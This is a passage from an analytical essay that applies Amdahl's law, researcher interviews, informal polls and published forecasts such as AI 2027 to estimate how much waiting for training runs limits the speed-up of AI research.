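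That ceiling is too high. If AI systems did all the hands-on work instantly, the first person's part would shrink to two days and the second person's to five. The project would take five days, which is only 2.4 times faster. The critical path would then be the second person's runs, which didn't affect the project's length before because there was time to spare.

The share to use in the formula is therefore the length of the longest chain of runs that must follow one another, divided by the project's current length. In this example it is 5/12, or 42%. Wang makes a similar point about chip design, where a faster tool may save no time if its output was already available before the next review.

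Adding up the waits of separate tasks causes the opposite error. *Glite ARF* (2026) describes coding agents that completed 167 tasks over 74 days in a project on word-sense disambiguation (working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses). Experiments took up most of the running time, and up to twelve tasks were in progress at once. Their waits overlapped, so the sum would greatly exaggerate the delay to the project.

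### From a project to a field

A limit on the speed of one project doesn't necessarily limit the field, because people start new projects before the old ones finish. A company can begin research for its next model while the current one trains. A month-long training run then delays the release of the current model, but it delays other research only if that research needs the result. If every project had to wait for the previous one, the field would have the same speed limit as its projects. If none did, the field could go faster by running more projects at once, as long as there were enough chips and ideas.

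The best-known attempts at this conversion don't use the share of time spent waiting. Redwood Research starts with "serial labor acceleration", which is how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI to match what they achieve with it. It guesses that the pace of finding better algorithms is proportional to this acceleration raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute for experiments raised to the power 0.45. If staff work four times as fast and compute stays the same, that pace becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood also guesses that a third of AI progress comes from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast.

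The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. Those values would change the 2.15 to 2.6 and 1.5 respectively. The formula also has no ceiling, so making the staff faster always helps a little more. Most importantly for waiting, Redwood leaves out the difference between more chips and faster chips, although more chips do little to speed up a series of runs that each depend on the one before. Redwood doubts that this makes a large difference in practice. If it is wrong, its formula will overstate the gains from very fast AI researchers.

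Reports about Anthropic suggest that researchers' productivity has risen more than the overall speed of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, mentions informal staff reports of a twelve-fold rise in researcher productivity at the same company. O'Shei suggests that faster coding puts more pressure on hardware and on checking results. That may be right, but people can also exaggerate their own productivity, and the two figures don't show how much of the gap comes from waiting.

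### Shares that nobody measured

Public arguments about AI research often use a hypothetical share of time. In an online forum discussion about speeding up OpenAI's researchers, one commenter supposed that they spend half their time waiting for training runs and half writing code. Making the coding ten times faster would then raise their output by about 80%. The arithmetic is correct and matches the bottom row of the table above.

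But the half is an assumption. If waiting took 30% of the time, the speed-up would be 2.7, and if it took 70%, it would be 1.4. The commenter also treated the share of time researchers spend waiting, which sounds like idle time, as the share of the project that can't go faster. The supposed waits came from a company-wide shortage of compute, so some of the waiting would presumably be queueing, which more chips could reduce. The other person in the exchange replied that a company with much faster staff would probably reorganise the work so that they waited less.

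In the same discussion, someone estimated that replacing staff with AI workers would cost about $400,000 a year. They imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would run only a quarter of the time "due to waiting for experiments, etc". The quarter was also a guess. They used it to lower the cost estimate, not to calculate a speed limit, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 75% of AI research consists of waiting. Using 75% as w in the formula would give a ceiling of 1.3.

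A participant in another forum thread, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, used a much smaller share. They imagined ten activities that AI doesn't help with much, said these must make up at least 1% of AI research, and concluded that progress could go at most 100 times faster. They called this argument oversimplified, because excellent choices about which experiments to run could make up for slowness elsewhere.

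Another participant replied that AI systems as good as people at those ten activities could also do them 30 times faster, which would raise the limit to 3,000. That is a good reply if the 1% consists of thinking or talking, since AI may later do quickly what it can't do now. It doesn't work for runs, because a chip takes just as long to train a model however fast the researcher thinks. The second participant accepted this and said that any argument against a 1,000-fold gain would have to be based on compute.

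People make similar arguments about other sciences. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and coming up with hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Doing both 100 times faster would then shorten the project by less than 5%. Blekhman says the rest of the time goes on things such as grant applications, which take 12 to 18 months, and breeding mice, which takes many months. The 5% is also a supposition, but the conclusion would be much the same at 10%, because the part that speeds up would still be small. When an argument depends on a small w, its conclusion is much more sensitive to the exact figure.

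### Why the share moves

Even a carefully measured share of time spent waiting for runs goes out of date when AI speeds up the other work. In the made-up 100-hour project below, waiting for runs takes 30 hours, coding takes 40, and everything else takes 30. First only coding becomes ten times faster, then all the work except the runs does.

| | At the start | Coding 10 times faster | All hands-on work 10 times faster |
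|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 30 hours (30%) | 30 hours (47%) | 30 hours (81%) |
| Coding | 40 hours (40%) | 4 hours (6%) | 4 hours (11%) |
| Everything else | 30 hours (30%) | 30 hours (47%) | 3 hours (8%) |
| Total | 100 hours | 64 hours | 37 hours |
| Speed-up so far | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Further speed-up still possible | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The share of time spent waiting rises from 30% to 47% and then to 81%, although no run gets longer. In practice, queues might also get longer as people submit more runs.

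A ceiling therefore has to be stated relative to the pace of research on a particular date. The 47% in the middle column gives a ceiling of 2.1 times the pace when that share was measured, which is still 3.3 times the pace at the start. Applying a share measured in 2026 to the speed of research in 2024 would understate the limit by more than a third.

OpenAI expects its own work to change in this way, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more and more of its researchers' effort. The same change may be starting in other sciences. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a study in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The researchers reported saving about seven hours a week by using AI, but nearly half also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

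For the same reason, the formula should not use the waiting shares of AI agents directly. When Peng and colleagues had agents improve a language model's use of software tools, the agent running on GPT-6 Astra spent 66% of the time waiting for training and grading, and the one running on Kimi K3 spent 88%. The hands-on part of these projects was already fast, so finding the share for a project done by people requires lengthening the hands-on time to what people would take.

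If the agents did hands-on work ten times faster than a person, their 66% waiting share would correspond to about 16% of a person's project time. For every 100 hours, the agent waited 66 and worked 34, and those 34 hours of work would have taken a person 340. The 88% would correspond to 42%. If the agents were 30 times faster, the shares would be 6% and 20%. Because the result depends so much on this factor, someone would have to time people on the same task before using agents' records in this way.

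### When people change what they work on

Amdahl's law compares the same work done at two speeds. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists a fixed split between the two parts of the job as one of the law's assumptions, but researchers have no reason to keep the split fixed. When coding gets faster, they can take on projects that need a lot of code and few long runs. If they do, the law understates how much they gain.

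METR (2026) worked through this objection using the example of an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. It measured the gain from AI in three ways: how much faster the engineer could do the old mix of work, how much more value the engineer produces after choosing a new mix, and how much longer the new mix would have taken without AI.

| What AI does | Old mix of work | Value produced | New mix of work |
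|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coding 2 times faster | +33% | about +41% | +50% |
| Makes coding 5 times faster | +67% | +124% | +200% |

The "old mix" column is Amdahl's law with a w of 50%. The value column is always at least as high, provided that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps them. The gap can be very large. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. If coding became 100 times faster, value would rise tenfold, but Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of just under 2. The ceiling therefore applies to the old kind of project, and progress could go past it if new kinds of project are good substitutes for the old ones.

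Kwa (2026), writing for METR, tried to estimate how well code can substitute for other research work. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of the values that people Kwa asked found reasonable. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work, as in Amdahl's law, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. But Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that researchers must be substituting code for other work, and estimated that they were probably between two and three times as productive as before.

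There are several replies to this:

- More code doesn't have to mean more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Kwa points out that AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and that people write code they barely need.
- Work that people only take on once it is cheap is often not worth much. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". One of the two began building personal apps when AI could make a working one in a single attempt. Having built almost none before suggests that the apps were never very valuable.
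- People seem to notice the difference themselves. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent said AI made them three times faster, but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

None of these models includes waiting, which is a more basic problem with using them to argue against a limit from waiting. Kwa's model divides a researcher's own time between code and everything else, so a long run that needs no attention barely counts. The 2.8 could therefore come from running more projects at once, with none of them finishing much sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites another old rule from computing, Gustafson's law of 1988, to describe this use of extra capacity.

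How much the objection weakens the ceiling therefore depends on what researchers can substitute for a long run. They might launch ten small runs together, or think more carefully about which experiment to do. Replacing a document with more code is a different kind of choice, so evidence about it is of little help in judging whether code or thought can replace a training result that the next step needs.

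## What do researchers' guesses about speed-ups imply?

Amdahl's law also works backwards. If we know how much faster a project would go with very fast workers, we can calculate the share of the project that could not speed up. Nobody has observed such a project, but a few groups have asked researchers to imagine one.

### Thirty fast copies of every colleague

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a hypothetical scenario. It published their answers a year later. In the scenario, 30 digital copies replace each person at an AI company. Each copy is as able as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much thinking to spend on research. Its supply of chips for experiments keeps growing at the pace of the previous few years, and it has extra chips to run the copies.

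The interviewer asked each person to pick a large project they had worked on for at least a month and to estimate how long it would take in this scenario. The interviewer later asked how quickly the company would make progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

Most of the five researchers said the running time of experiments would be the main limit. But one of them was worried about the backlog of runs waiting for chips, which is a different problem. Forethought discusses both under the heading of compute, so it is slightly too strong to say that most researchers blamed running time.

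The table gives each person's numbers. The third column is a new calculation rather than a figure from Forethought or the interviewees. It applies Amdahl's law to the second column.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Implied serial fraction | Guesses about AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "50% faster" | 66% | 3 years' progress in 2 years, 10 in 4 or 5, 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 48% to 7% | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
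| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 9% to 6% | 60 years' progress in 3 years |
| 4 | 10 times | 7% | 3 years' progress in under 4 months, 10 in 3 or 4 years |
| 5 | No estimate | None | 3 years' progress in 1 year, 10 in 1 or 2 |

To get the third column, let S be the speed-up and k how many times faster the hands-on work goes. Solving the formula for the serial fraction w gives:

w = (k/S − 1) / (k − 1)

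If work other than unavoidable runs speeds up 30-fold (k = 30) and the whole project speeds up 10-fold (S = 10), the runs' share of the original project time (w) is 2/29, or about 7%. For example, in a 100-day project with 7 days of unavoidable runs, the other 93 days of work shrink to about 3, so the project takes about 10 days.

The implied shares run from 6% to 66%, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a forecaster. Researcher 2's guess of 2 to 10 times covers most of that range by itself, because runs would fill about half the project if the speed-up were 2 times but only a small part of it if the speed-up were 10 times.

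### What the calculation leaves out

"50% faster" could mean that the project goes at 1.5 times the speed or that it takes half the time. The second meaning is a speed-up of 2, which would lower Researcher 1's serial fraction from 66% to 48%. Researcher 1 also thought three years of progress would take two, a speed-up of 1.5, which fits the first meaning better. But their answers for 10 and 30 years imply speed-ups of between 2 and 3, so it is hard to be sure which they meant.

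Another complication is that copies don't need to sleep. A copy that thinks 30 times as fast and also works nights and weekends does about 126 times as much in a calendar week as a person working 40 hours. This matters for interpreting Researcher 3's answer. Researcher 3 cautiously estimated that an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, but thought there was some chance it would take only two to seven days. Even seven days is a speed-up of about 35, and with k = 30 the formula then gives a serial fraction below zero.

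The answer makes sense if the copies work around the clock. Eight months of 40-hour weeks is about 1,400 hours, which a copy would finish in 46 hours, or about two days. A two-day project would therefore leave no time for experiments to run, while a seven-day project would leave about five days, or 2% of the original eight months.

It isn't clear how many of the five thought about this. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, says the interviewer explicitly asked people to take it into account. The script Forethought published doesn't mention sleep, although at least one interviewee brought up working without breaks. Using 126 for k raises Researcher 4's share from 7% to 9% and leaves Researcher 1's at 66%.

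The formula also leaves out the number of copies (30) and includes only their speed. If the copies can split up the hands-on work, that work goes more than 30 times faster. This doesn't change the results much, because even if hands-on work were infinitely fast, the serial fractions for speed-ups of 1.5, 2, 8 and 10 would be 67%, 50%, 12.5% and 10%.

The extra copies matter more if they reduce the running time, for example by watching every run and stopping it once the answer is clear, or by checking the code so carefully that nobody has to repeat a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that 30 times as many workers would make research about three times as fast, with a range of 1.5 to 6, even if compute is the limit. If that were true of Researcher 4's project, faster thinking would account for only a factor of 3.3 of the speed-up, and the implied serial fraction would be 28% instead of 7%.

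Better choice of experiments has a similar effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland use it to answer the objection that a task taking 10% of researchers' time limits the speed-up to tenfold. They imagine an AI system that is much better than people at choosing experiments but no faster at carrying them out. If carrying them out took half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would seem to allow at most a twofold gain, but the system could beat that by choosing more informative experiments. This is right, since a project that needs half as many runs has half as much running time, but the size of the gain depends on how much better the choices can get.

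Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One thought that choosing close to optimally "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can get at it. This view implies that most of today's runs are necessary. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, where a few are far more valuable than the rest, so better selection could help a lot. That would mean many of today's runs are unnecessary.

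Finally, the script asked how long the same past project would take "starting today". A project from 2021 would have run on older and fewer chips than the company had in March 2024, so some of the imagined gain may come from hardware. Growing compute affects the answers about a decade of progress even more, because a company that makes ten years of progress in two years gets only two years of growth in its chips. This may be why Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up over three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten, though they didn't explain the difference.

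Some of these omissions raise the implied share and others lower it. The result is roughly the share that would remain after very capable AI systems had reorganised the project, which for most projects is smaller than the share of time spent waiting for runs today.

### Five times or fourteen

The interviewer also read out a list of possible ways around the compute limit and asked how much each would help. Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that these answers don't fit with the researchers' estimates of the overall speed-up in progress. They put the average of the five overall estimates at about 5 times, but the separate factors multiply to an average of about 14 times.

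Both are geometric averages, meaning the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together. The 5 is easy to reproduce from each person's answer for the shortest period. Researchers 1, 4 and 5 also gave answers for ten years, which average about 3.5 times. Their answers for three years have the same average, even though each of them changed their estimate a lot between the two periods.

The 14 is harder to check because some answers were in words. Researcher 4 said smaller experiments would "massively" speed things up, and Researcher 2 ranked several factors relative to fixing bugs without giving numbers. Kokotajlo and Lifland must have either picked numbers for these answers or left them out. For the three who did give four numbers, the products look like this:

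| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better use of resources | Product | Overall pace (direct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 | 400 to 20,000 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.4 to 1.5 | 3 |

Much of the gap between 14 and 5 comes from Researcher 3, who thought better use of people and chips alone could speed up an entire project 10 to 100 times, despite having just estimated 8 to 11 times for the whole scenario. Researcher 5's factors, by contrast, multiply to half their direct answer.

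Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the mismatch to large uncertainty and the short time people had to think, and that is surely part of it. But the two kinds of answer also measure different things. Except for better use of resources, the factors describe how much faster the experiments would go. If experiments take half of a project, making them ten times faster speeds up the project by only 1.8 times. The factors also overlap. Teams usually try large experiments at small scale first, which already removes most of the bugs, so the gains from perfect code and from smaller tests are partly the same.

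In the formula, the average of 5 gives a serial fraction of 17%, and the average of 14 gives 4%. Answers from the same five people in the same hour would therefore imply speed-up ceilings of about 6 and 25.

### A tenth of the chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used the effect of having fewer chips to estimate how much faster a company would go if all its researchers worked 30 times faster on the same chips. Each researcher would have only a thirtieth as many chip-hours per hour of thinking. So, the argument goes, their progress per hour of thinking should match that of an ordinary researcher with a thirtieth of the usual chips. Multiplying that reduced speed by 30 gives the speed-up in calendar time.

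To find the reduced speed, they relied on two informal polls:

- A Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked how much faster people's research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 20% faster, 37% picked the middle option, and 37% said more than twice as fast.
- A Slack poll of AI safety researchers, with six data points, asked the same question and also how much slower research would go with a tenth of the compute. The median answers were 1.18 times as fast with more and 0.6 times as fast with less.

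The six data points for a tenth of the compute come from five people. One said theory would go just as fast and empirical work half as fast, which Kokotajlo and Lifland counted as two answers. The lowest answer was 0.2. The Twitter poll has the same problem with percentages as Researcher 1's answer. The published results describe the middle option as "20-200% faster", which literally means 1.2 to 3 times as fast, but Kokotajlo and Lifland evidently took it to mean 1.2 to 2 times.

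They then lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 because the people who answered probably use less compute than researchers at the leading companies. They call this step speculation. A larger survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers who used more compute were more worried about lacking it. This supports lowering the number but doesn't show by how much.

The last step goes from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. Under a constant power law, every tenfold cut in compute multiplies speed by the same number, here 0.4. A thirtyfold cut is about 1.48 tenfold cuts, so it multiplies speed by 0.4 to the power 1.48, which is 0.26. Kokotajlo and Lifland write the same formula but give the result as 0.22. Thirty times 0.22 is 6.6, which they round to 7, while 30 times 0.26 is 7.8.

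The slip matters much less than the choice of 0.4:

| Speed left with a tenth of the compute | Speed left with a thirtieth | Speed-up if staff work 30 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest Slack answer) | 9% | 2.8 |
| 40% (Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess) | 26% | 7.8 |
| 60% (Slack median) | 47% | 14 |
| 100% (theory) | 100% | 30 |

The power law's exponent may also not be constant. If a tenth of the compute left 40% of the speed, ten times more compute should make research 2.5 times as fast. The median Twitter answer was under 2, and the Slack group's was 1.18. People apparently expect to lose more from a cut than they would gain from an increase, which is consistent with diminishing returns. If the loss gets steeper with each further cut, the true figure for a thirtieth of the compute would be below 26%, and 22% might be a reasonable estimate even if the formula behind it is wrong. Redwood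 Research's guess of 0.45 for the compute exponent also gives 22%.

After making the estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland realised that AIs doing research would work around the clock without sleeping, so Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo preferred to keep it, partly because the polls asked about having ten times less compute and they didn't want to extend the answers to 60 or 100 times less.

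### Why a shortage of chips isn't waiting

A speed-up of 7 with k = 30 corresponds to a serial fraction of 11%, roughly in line with Researchers 3 and 4. This agreement may mean little, because the poll asked how much research depends on the amount of compute, and a person's answer to that can be almost unrelated to how long they wait.

A hypothetical researcher in a group with 100 chips runs ten tests one after another. Each test takes ten hours on a single chip, and the researcher spends an hour before each one deciding what to do. Ignoring nights, the project takes 110 hours. If the group lost 90 of its chips, this researcher could work at the same pace, provided they kept their one chip, and would truthfully answer "no slower". Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's method, that answer would imply a 30-fold speed-up from faster thinking. But the ten hours of thinking would shrink to 20 minutes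 while the runs still took 100 hours, so the project would go only 1.1 times as fast.

The method can also fail in the other direction. Another hypothetical group has ten chips and 1,000 unrelated ideas, each of which needs one hour on one chip. The runs take 100 hours. With one chip they would take 1,000, so the group would say that a tenth of the compute leaves a tenth of the speed, and the method would predict no gain from faster staff. That is correct while the group has ten chips. But the ideas don't depend on each other's results, so with 1,000 chips the whole list would take an hour.

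The argument treats having fewer chip-hours per hour of thought as equivalent to having fewer chips, but the two differ in how long each run seems to take. When an ordinary researcher loses chips, a ten-hour run on one chip still takes ten hours. To a researcher who thinks 30 times faster, the same run feels like 300 hours. Poll respondents had no reason to consider this difference.

Asking about slower staff might get closer. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with the same compute as a normal one but a fifth as many employees, who are 50 times slower and somewhat less able. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect large gains from very fast AI researchers, unless the two cases are asymmetric in some way.

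The guesses above can be tested this way. Ignoring the slow company's smaller and weaker staff, a project with a serial fraction of 66% would take about 18 times as long there, and one with 7% would take about 47 times as long. The power law behind the 7-fold figure gives about ten times as long. Anyone who finds one of these numbers absurd has a reason to revise the guess behind it.

### Who was asked, and when

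Forethought found its five interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. With so few people, leaving out Researcher 3 alone lowers the average speed-up of overall progress from about 5 to 3.5.

The interviewees' answers may not have been fully independent either. One interviewee said they were glad to hear that people thought compute would be a bottleneck, because the alternative "just sounds terrifying". They had evidently learned what others had answered, though perhaps only after giving their own estimates, and they wanted that answer to be true.

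The polls were about each person's own research, which is easier to judge than a company of digital copies. They have more responses, but Kokotajlo and Lifland call them informal and nonscientific. Only the handful of Slack respondents answered the question the calculation needs. The 185 Twitter answers are about extra compute, so they can't be used directly.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were somewhat reassured that two methods gave nearly the same forecast. Starting from the polls, they estimated that AI systems as good as the best human researchers, but 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, would speed up the search for better algorithms by a factor of 26. Starting from the interviews, they got 24. A third method, which multiplied their own guesses for separate factors, gave 417, which they set aside as too high.

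The agreement is weaker than it looks because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing typical researchers with the best ones, which came from a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both also include large adjustments that the forecasters chose themselves. In the interview method, they doubled the answers because they attribute about half of AI progress to bigger training runs, and in the poll method, they changed 0.6 to 0.4.

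People's guesses about speed also depend on how the question is worded. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, METR asked about the value of AI in several ways, two of which should have given almost the same answer, and found a meaningful gap between them. It also examined the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. Two of them had public work that METR could see, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. The respondents were describing their own past month, so there is no reason to expect guesses about an imaginary company to be more accurate. It isn't clear which way those guesses would err, though, because people who overrate today's AI tools may not overrate imaginary ones.

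The interview answers are also out of date because they describe projects from before March 2024, when researchers still wrote most of their code by hand. The same projects would have a larger serial fraction today.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the successor to the AI 2027 forecasts, treats compute for experiments more carefully than they did. The older forecast of when AI would take over coding counted only labour, and adding experiment compute moved the date about a year later. In the newer model, faster coding also helps less and less as a company runs short of compute for experiments. The paper acknowledges that only some of its numbers are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

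Lifland had earlier dealt with waiting more directly in a simulation he wrote in early 2024. It contains a pool of possible experiments, each with its own value and duration. *Pseudocode for the model*, which seems to describe this simulation, gives each of 10,000 experiments separate times for designing it, designing and writing the software, running it and analysing the results. The running time is measured in weeks of elapsed time, which the polls left out. But the program draws these times from probability distributions instead of records of real experiments, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say they haven't found time to explore the approach in detail.

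## How much of the waiting is unavoidable?

More chips, closer attention or a worker who never sleeps would remove most causes of blocking time. Only the delay that would remain with all three belongs in the serial fraction. Nobody seems to have divided a real project's blocking time this way, so this section uses an invented example.

### One night's delay, by cause

A researcher submits a run at 5 pm and goes home. The run waits two hours for available chips, trains a model for twelve hours on eight chips and finishes at 7 am. The researcher reads the result at 9 am, so the project has been on hold for 16 hours.

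| Cause of the delay | Hours | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The run queued for chips | 2 | More chips, or a higher place in the queue |
| The researcher chose a twelve-hour run to fill the night, though six hours would have answered the question | 6 | Someone awake at 1 am to use an earlier result |
| The run carried on after the answer was clear | 2 | A person or an AI agent watching it |
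| The run used 8 chips when it could have used 32 | 2.5 | More chips per run |
| The finished result lay unread until morning | 2 | A reader who doesn't sleep |
| The run's calculations had to follow one another | 1.5 | Nothing available at the time |

The last row, 1.5 hours or 9% of the night, doesn't depend on the order in which the causes are removed, but the other rows do. The example assumes that 32 chips would run the job about 2.7 times as fast as 8. If the researcher had added the chips first, the twelve-hour run would have shrunk to 4.5 hours, so a shortage of chips would account for 7.5 hours instead of 2.5. Researchers in identical situations could therefore give different answers when surveyed about the main cause of their delays.

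Some waiting is unavoidable because training adjusts a model in small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips can share the work within a step, but beyond some number they spend more time exchanging data than calculating. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the "serial depth" of an experiment. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, points out that more compute lets a company run more experiments side by side, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten each one.

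More efficient algorithms could also reduce waiting. Tom Davidson notes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that a company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. It could presumably also finish each experiment sooner on the same chips. The serial fraction therefore depends on the hardware and algorithms available at the time.

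Queues are harder to predict, because the agents that save researchers time also use chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The quoted sentence doesn't include the starting share. If it was 0.1%, agents would now use 10% of OpenAI's research compute, and some experiments would start later as a result.

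The waiting caused by unwatched runs may be the easiest to avoid. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that even medium-sized experiments at leading companies commonly ran overnight with nobody watching. This is probably less common now that agents do some of the monitoring.

A project can also stall because an agent is waiting for a person. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk about letting agents work on a research problem, Bakouch (2026) described a Claude Code agent that was idle about a third of the time. It would say it couldn't beat the record, then stop until Bakouch told it to try a new direction. Codex, given the same job, was almost never idle. The total duration of the first agent's project therefore includes hours that weren't spent on experiments.

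### Why present habits mislead in both directions

Elapsed time overstates the serial fraction, because people choose the length of many runs to suit their own sleep. In the invented ten-day project, runs blocked progress for 88 of 240 hours, which limited the project to 2.7 times its present speed. Four of those runs lasted 16 hours overnight. If six hours each would have been enough, the blocking time falls to 48 hours and the limit rises to 5 times. Nobody at the company had a reason to check whether shorter runs would do, because a result at 11 pm was no more useful to them than one at 9 am.

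Surveys of working hours can err the other way, since an overnight run takes up no working hours. A forecaster who knew only the same researcher's daytime hours would put the ceiling at 10.

People also avoid slow experiments, so records of their time leave those out. Suppose a group has 20 questions that a two-hour test can settle and three that need a two-week run, and each question takes a week of coding and thinking. If the group starts with the quick ones, its runs take about 1% of the time for the first 20 weeks. An AI system that did the coding and thinking almost instantly would finish those 20 in under two days and have only the two-week runs left. If those had to run one after another, it would spend nearly all of the next six weeks waiting.

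How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can replace the slow ones. Davidson has a good argument that they often can. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer experiments near that size. If researchers had needed such experiments, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Davidson says it hasn't. But this evidence comes from roughly the present pace of progress, so it doesn't show that researchers could do without large experiments at ten times that pace.

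### From 100 times faster coding to five times faster research

The AI 2027 forecast contains the most detailed published guess at how these delays would limit research once coding takes almost no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company can run 30 copies for each of its human researchers on 5% of its chips. Given the number of copies and their skill, they suppose that coding goes about 100 times faster.

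They expect research to go only about five times faster. People still have to wait for runs, discuss the results and decide what to try next, and the AI system doesn't help much with any of that. The five comes from multiplying these guesses:

| Change | Guessed effect on research speed | Delay it would reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use of compute, with most of the chips going to the best project | 1.5 to 3 | Queues, and runs that more chips would shorten |
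| Smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 | Long runs |
| Less waste, through checking code first and stopping runs early | 1.2 to 2 | Repeated runs, and runs left going |
| Fancier experiments that test several things at once | 1.1 to 1.5 | The number of runs in a row |
| Lack of diversity, since copies share blind spots | 0.8 to 1 | None (this slows research) |

The third column is an interpretation, since Kokotajlo and Lifland don't sort their factors by type of delay. The product of the factors has a median of 5.8 and a 90% range of 3.4 to 10. They settled on 5 and said their real uncertainty was wider than that range.

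The range depends on the errors in the five guesses being independent, since assuming so reproduces it almost exactly. But the same two people made all five guesses, so the errors may be related. The result could be as low as 1.9, the product of the low ends, if the two were too hopeful about everything, or as high as 18, the product of the high ends, if they were too cautious.

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't estimate how a project's time is split between coding and runs, which we would need to know to apply Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a project, making it 100 times faster speeds up the project by just under 2. The remaining factor of 2.5 in their forecast would have to come from better use of chips. Their forecast may therefore depend more on how far researchers can reduce avoidable blocking time than on the coding hours saved.

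Anthropic's experience agrees with the general picture. Kwa quotes the company's April 2026 description of its own acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". But coding there had not become 100 times faster, so the step from 100 to 5 remains untested. In Kwa's model, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code means that researchers produce eight times as much code per hour if they still spend half their time coding, or about 23 times as much if that share has dropped to 17%.

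### Would one team with all the chips wait less?

The largest factor in the table depends on a claim about how companies share chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a company that puts most of its compute into one big training run and divides the rest among teams that each do about one small training run a week. While one team writes code, its chips run another team's experiment. They guess that giving the best team 100% of the compute instead of 20% would make that team only about 1.5 times as fast today, because its chips would sit idle while it wrote code. With superhuman coders, they think the same change would make it about five times as fast.

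The 1.5 contains a hidden estimate of waiting. If runs get five times shorter on five times the chips, a gain of 1.5 means that runs take 42% of the team's time and everything else takes 58%. Making everything else 100 times faster then gives a gain of 4.7 from the extra chips, which is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's five. So their two guesses fit together, but only if runs shorten in proportion to the chips they get:

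| Part of each run that extra chips can't shorten | Speed-up from five times the chips, once coding is nearly free |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| 10% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.7 |
| All of it | 1.0 |

Time spent deciding what to run next also reduces the gain. If 10 of the 58 percentage points are thinking and discussion, which faster coding doesn't shorten, the figure in the first row drops from 4.7 to 2.8. A team that runs small tests one after another, each on a single chip, belongs in the last row and would wait just as long with all of the company's chips.

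Taking turns with all the chips can shorten the average wait, even though the other teams have to wait while one team uses everything. Suppose five teams each need a run that takes five days on a fifth of the chips, or one day on all of them. If they run side by side, all five results arrive on day five. If they take turns, one result arrives each day from day one to day five. The average wait falls from five days to three, and no team waits longer than before.

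That holds only if runs speed up in proportion to the number of chips. If five times the chips made a run only three times as fast, the average wait would be five days, the same as before, and the last team would wait more than eight. The company could still benefit by putting its most valuable run first, which is the advantage Kokotajlo and Lifland emphasise. Whether its researchers as a whole would wait less depends on how much its runs speed up with more chips, and they give no data on that.

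### Does the slowest step set the pace?

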